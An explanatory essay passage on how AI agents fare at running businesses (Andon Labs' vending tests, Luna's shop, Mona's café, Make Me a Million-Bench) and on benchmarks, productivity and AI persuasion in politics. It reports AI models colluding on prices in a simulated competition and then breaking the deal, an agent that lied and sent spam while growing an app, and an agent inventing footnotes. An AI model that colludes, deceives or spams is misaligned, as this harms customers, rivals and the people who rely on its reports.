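In another version, several models compete and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The models started to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. A simulation can therefore include rivals that adapt, but these rivals are AI models, and real companies that agree on prices risk prosecution.

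In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, with an AI manager called Luna. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Luna received $100,000 and a corporate credit card, and the lease costs $7,500 a month. Luna chose the stock, advertised jobs and interviewed about 20 people by video call with the camera off. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and can step in if Luna makes an illegal or unethical decision.

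Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory for existing policies. In July, when Luna was running on a newer model, another employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna recorded no issue.

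By September the money was down to $60,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from SFGATE, a local news site, who found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon and wrote that revenue lagged far behind the cost of running the AI. Five months' rent alone comes to $37,500, so unless sales covered the wages, Andon Labs probably paid some of the store's bills separately, and the store's true loss is larger than the drop in its balance.

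Andon Labs co-founder Axel Backlund thinks Luna can do each task in running a shop but may lack "a strategic element" (*When an AI agent opens a new store*). It's unclear how much of the shop's loss is Luna's fault, because many new shops with human managers also lose money in their first months. A fair test would have a person run a shop on a similar street with the same budget.

Mona, the AI manager of Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, has made simpler mistakes. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays the story that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. In November, *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), from the Vietnamese news site Kenh14, reported that the café was still losing money. To avoid throwing away unsold pastries, Mona had stopped ordering them, leaving almost nothing to eat except packaged chocolate balls. Waste fell, but hungry customers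 walked out. A till doesn't record what people would have bought, so Mona may have had little data on the customers it was losing.

In the newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three models each started five businesses of their own devising, with no existing shop or customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a way to take payments, web hosting and email. The models could not contact strangers to sell to them, and had to offer something that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot. All 15 businesses lost money.

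| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent the least. A model that spent nothing would have beaten it, so the ranking doesn't measure business skill well. Most human founders would also lose money in their first 77 hours. But the 15 businesses made 12 sales in total, which suggests that the models could set up a shop much more easily than they could attract visitors.

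The same problem appeared when Bottleneck Labs, an AI start-up, gave an agent a working iPhone app and told it to grow the business. The company's *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* reports that the agent improved the app's code but spent most of its 24 hours looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue, and the company says the agent lied and sent spam.

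These results help explain why simulated businesses do better than real ones. Vending-Bench tests whether a model can order stock, set prices and keep track of its plans for a year, but the simulation supplies the customers. The real businesses did worst at finding customers.

### High scores on office tasks

Models do much better when somebody else has found the customer and defined the job. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, published in September 2025, contains 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, from 44 occupations. Professionals compare the AI's work with that of a human expert without knowing which is which. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched the experts and Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better, yet the effect on the economy remained muted.

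Epoch's explanation is that a benchmark has to be quick to run again and again, so its designers choose clean tasks with a definite end. Real jobs are messier. To illustrate this, an Epoch researcher spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI agents to do each of three tasks from his own work:

- Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model. The site worked, but many of its predictions were wrong.
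- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from survey data. After two rounds of feedback, with about 40 comments, he still preferred to start again from scratch.
- ChatGPT Atlas copied an article into a newsletter editor but invented the footnotes.

He gave even odds that AI would manage the website by late 2027, the copying by mid-2028 and the article around the end of 2028. He doesn't expect this to end his job, because other tasks would become the bottleneck. If AI wrote better questions for Epoch's podcast, for example, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording.

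This was one person's informal test, and all three agents are now out of date. The muted economic effect is also weak evidence that GDPval misses something important, because GPT-5.2 had been available for only about two months when Epoch published its article. Companies could not have reorganised in that time even if the benchmark measured their work perfectly.

The Remote Labor Index, published by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety in October 2025, gives a more direct comparison. It uses 240 real freelance projects, including architecture, video and game design, and measures whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them. Models of the same generation had done far better on GDPval a few weeks earlier, where the best one matched or beat the human expert on nearly half of the tasks.

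Several differences between the tests could explain this. The freelance projects took people almost 30 hours on average, and many involved drawings or 3D models, which AI handled poorly in 2025. The result may not hold for newer models, but it shows how much a score can depend on who chose the tasks and what counts as finished.

### When only part of the work speeds up

Companies get far more help from AI in writing software than in most other work, so their software output shows what happens when one step speeds up much more than the others. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that AI use among 802 developers was associated with 2.09 times as many pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. A colleague usually has to review each change before it goes in, so reviewing can become the bottleneck, as it did at Anthropic.

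In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but raised releases, the finished versions sent to users, by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match.

If coding originally took about 36% of the time needed for a release, then by Amdahl's law, making coding 2.8 times as fast and leaving everything else the same would make releases come 1.3 times as fast. This is a rough illustration, because 2.8 times (a 180% increase) is the top of the range and a release may now contain more improvements than before. The downloads are harder to dismiss. People have no more time to use software, so much of the extra output has to compete for the same attention.

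### Bradley's objection and Clark's reply

Jack Clark of Anthropic expects AI to help existing companies and also to give rise to new ones that spend heavily on computers or AI services and employ few people. These firms would form a "machine economy" inside the human one and trade more and more with each other. Eventually, AI systems might run some of them entirely.

Herbie Bradley, whose writing influenced Tom Reed's essay, disagreed in an exchange with Clark. He doesn't expect fully automated companies to become more than a small part of the economy. He thinks most of the value of a new technology comes when large existing companies adopt it. Selling to them and distributing a product depend heavily on bargaining between people, which is very different from the parts of AI research that machines can do. He sees Anthropic's own partnership with private equity as, in some sense, a bet against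 a largely automated economy.

Bradley prefers the economists' O-ring model to Amdahl's law. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, the quality of each step multiplies the quality of the others:

value of the product = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

Suppose an app company scores 0.9 out of 1 on each of design, coding and testing, but only 0.1 on finding customers. Multiplying the four scores gives about 0.073. If AI makes the first three steps perfect, the result rises only to 0.1. Doubling only the original score for finding customers would raise it to about 0.146. GutCheck, the app that Bottleneck Labs gave to its agent, looks much like this example.

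People usually apply Amdahl's law as if the division of work were fixed, but when AI does the coding, programmers can spend their time on customers and improve the weakest step. Clark agreed that people would probably raise the quality of whatever AI couldn't yet do.

Clark conceded more about automated companies than his essay might suggest. He replied that some would certainly appear but would be very minor for the first few years, and compared them to the almost fully automated firms in cryptocurrency and trading. He expected companies to become faster and need less labour even if AI got better only at engineering. He and Bradley therefore disagree mainly about what happens after the first few years.

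Clark also said that AI should get good at any field where it can quickly try an idea, see the result and try again. Some kinds of selling fit that description better than others. An online advertiser can compare two slogans within hours, but a company selling software to a hospital may wait a year for a decision and may never learn why it lost the sale.

Some evidence suggests that AI can bargain. *Andon Labs lance Pion* describes a test in which Claude models bought and sold goods for 69 Anthropic employees and made 186 deals worth about $4,000. The models' performance differed sharply between versions of the market, but participants couldn't tell. The results may not carry over to business deals with higher stakes, though, because colleagues selling their old belongings have little to lose. A hospital that buys faulty software needs somebody it can hold responsible.

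### Competing without being adopted

An AI-run firm could start from nothing and organise all its work around AI, much as a new factory could place its machines to suit electric motors. If it charged less or did better work, customers could switch to it without anyone at an old company having to agree to change.

AI could also make up for poor judgement by making many attempts. The 15 businesses in Andon Labs' test lost an average of $183 each. At that rate, a thousand businesses would lose $183,000, so a single success worth $1 million would more than pay for the failures. Human founders can't work this way, because each failure may take them years.

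But nobody has shown that even one in a thousand would succeed. The attempts would not be independent either, since a thousand shops run by the same model might have similar ideas and bid against each other for the same advertising space. They would also have to compete with people who use the same AI and already have customers.

Delaware, where many American companies are registered, requires every director to be human. The law is still a smaller obstacle than it may appear, because a person could hold that position and follow the AI's advice, much as Andon Labs is the legal employer of Luna's staff. Banks and regulators would still want that person to answer for mistakes, so most owners would probably keep some control.

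Bradley also argues that if AI can do the whole of a service, competition should push its price down to slightly more than the cost of running the AI. If the price of a translation fell from $100 to $1 and people ordered ten times as many, spending on translation would drop by 90%, even though AI firms would be doing nearly all the work. Automated companies could therefore replace most human firms in the services they sell while making up only a small share of the economy.

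### From persuading a voter to governing

AI may be better at the human side of selling than Bradley's argument suggests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had out-persuaded debate champions. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A donation is a better measure of persuasion than a stated opinion because it costs the giver money. The paper was a preprint and had not yet been peer reviewed.

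Persuasion is also easier to practise than most political skills. A conversation takes minutes, researchers can measure the result straight away, and thousands of people can take part at once. An AI company could train a model on such conversations, so persuasion is much closer to a containerised task than winning an election is.

People in an experiment have agreed to talk, but a campaign has to get the attention of voters who would rather do something else. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 49 field experiments. Their best estimate was that contact from campaigns and advertising had no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. Most voters already know which party they prefer, and they hear from both sides.

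Even a small effect could matter in a close race. If AI talks with 10% of a million voters and changes the vote of three in every hundred of them, it changes 3,000 votes. If the other campaign uses an equally good AI on as many people, the two effects roughly cancel, so the advantage would last only as long as one side had a better model or more willing listeners.

Lyndon Johnson's own career illustrates what else it takes to win. In 1948 he won the Texas runoff for the Democratic Senate nomination by 87 votes out of nearly a million. About 200 of his votes appeared six days after the election in a single ballot box, in a county that a political boss controlled. A party committee then confirmed his victory by 29 votes to 28, and a Supreme Court justice blocked an order that would have kept his name off the ballot.

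Johnson's opponent would have won easily if an AI system had persuaded 3,000 more people to vote for him. But the race was so close that the result depended on who controlled the count, who sat on the committee and which lawyers reached the right judge first. Johnson had spent years building relationships with such people. An AI adviser could have told a rival which committee members to visit, but those members would have wanted favours from somebody with the power to grant them.

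Governing involves more of this kind of bargaining. A senator who trades her vote for a new bridge has to trust the other side to keep its promise after she votes. An AI system can't hold office, so the promise has to come from a politician she can punish later by withholding her next vote. AI could still have great influence by working for that politician. It could draft the bill, predict how each senator would vote and suggest what to offer them.

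How much an AI adviser would help in political contests depends on how good its advice was and whether politicians followed it. They might trust an adviser that had often been right, but building such a record in national politics would take years. A government that already controlled its courts, police and legislature would rely much less on persuading people, so an AI that was bad at winning elections could still be useful to a ruler who didn't hold them.
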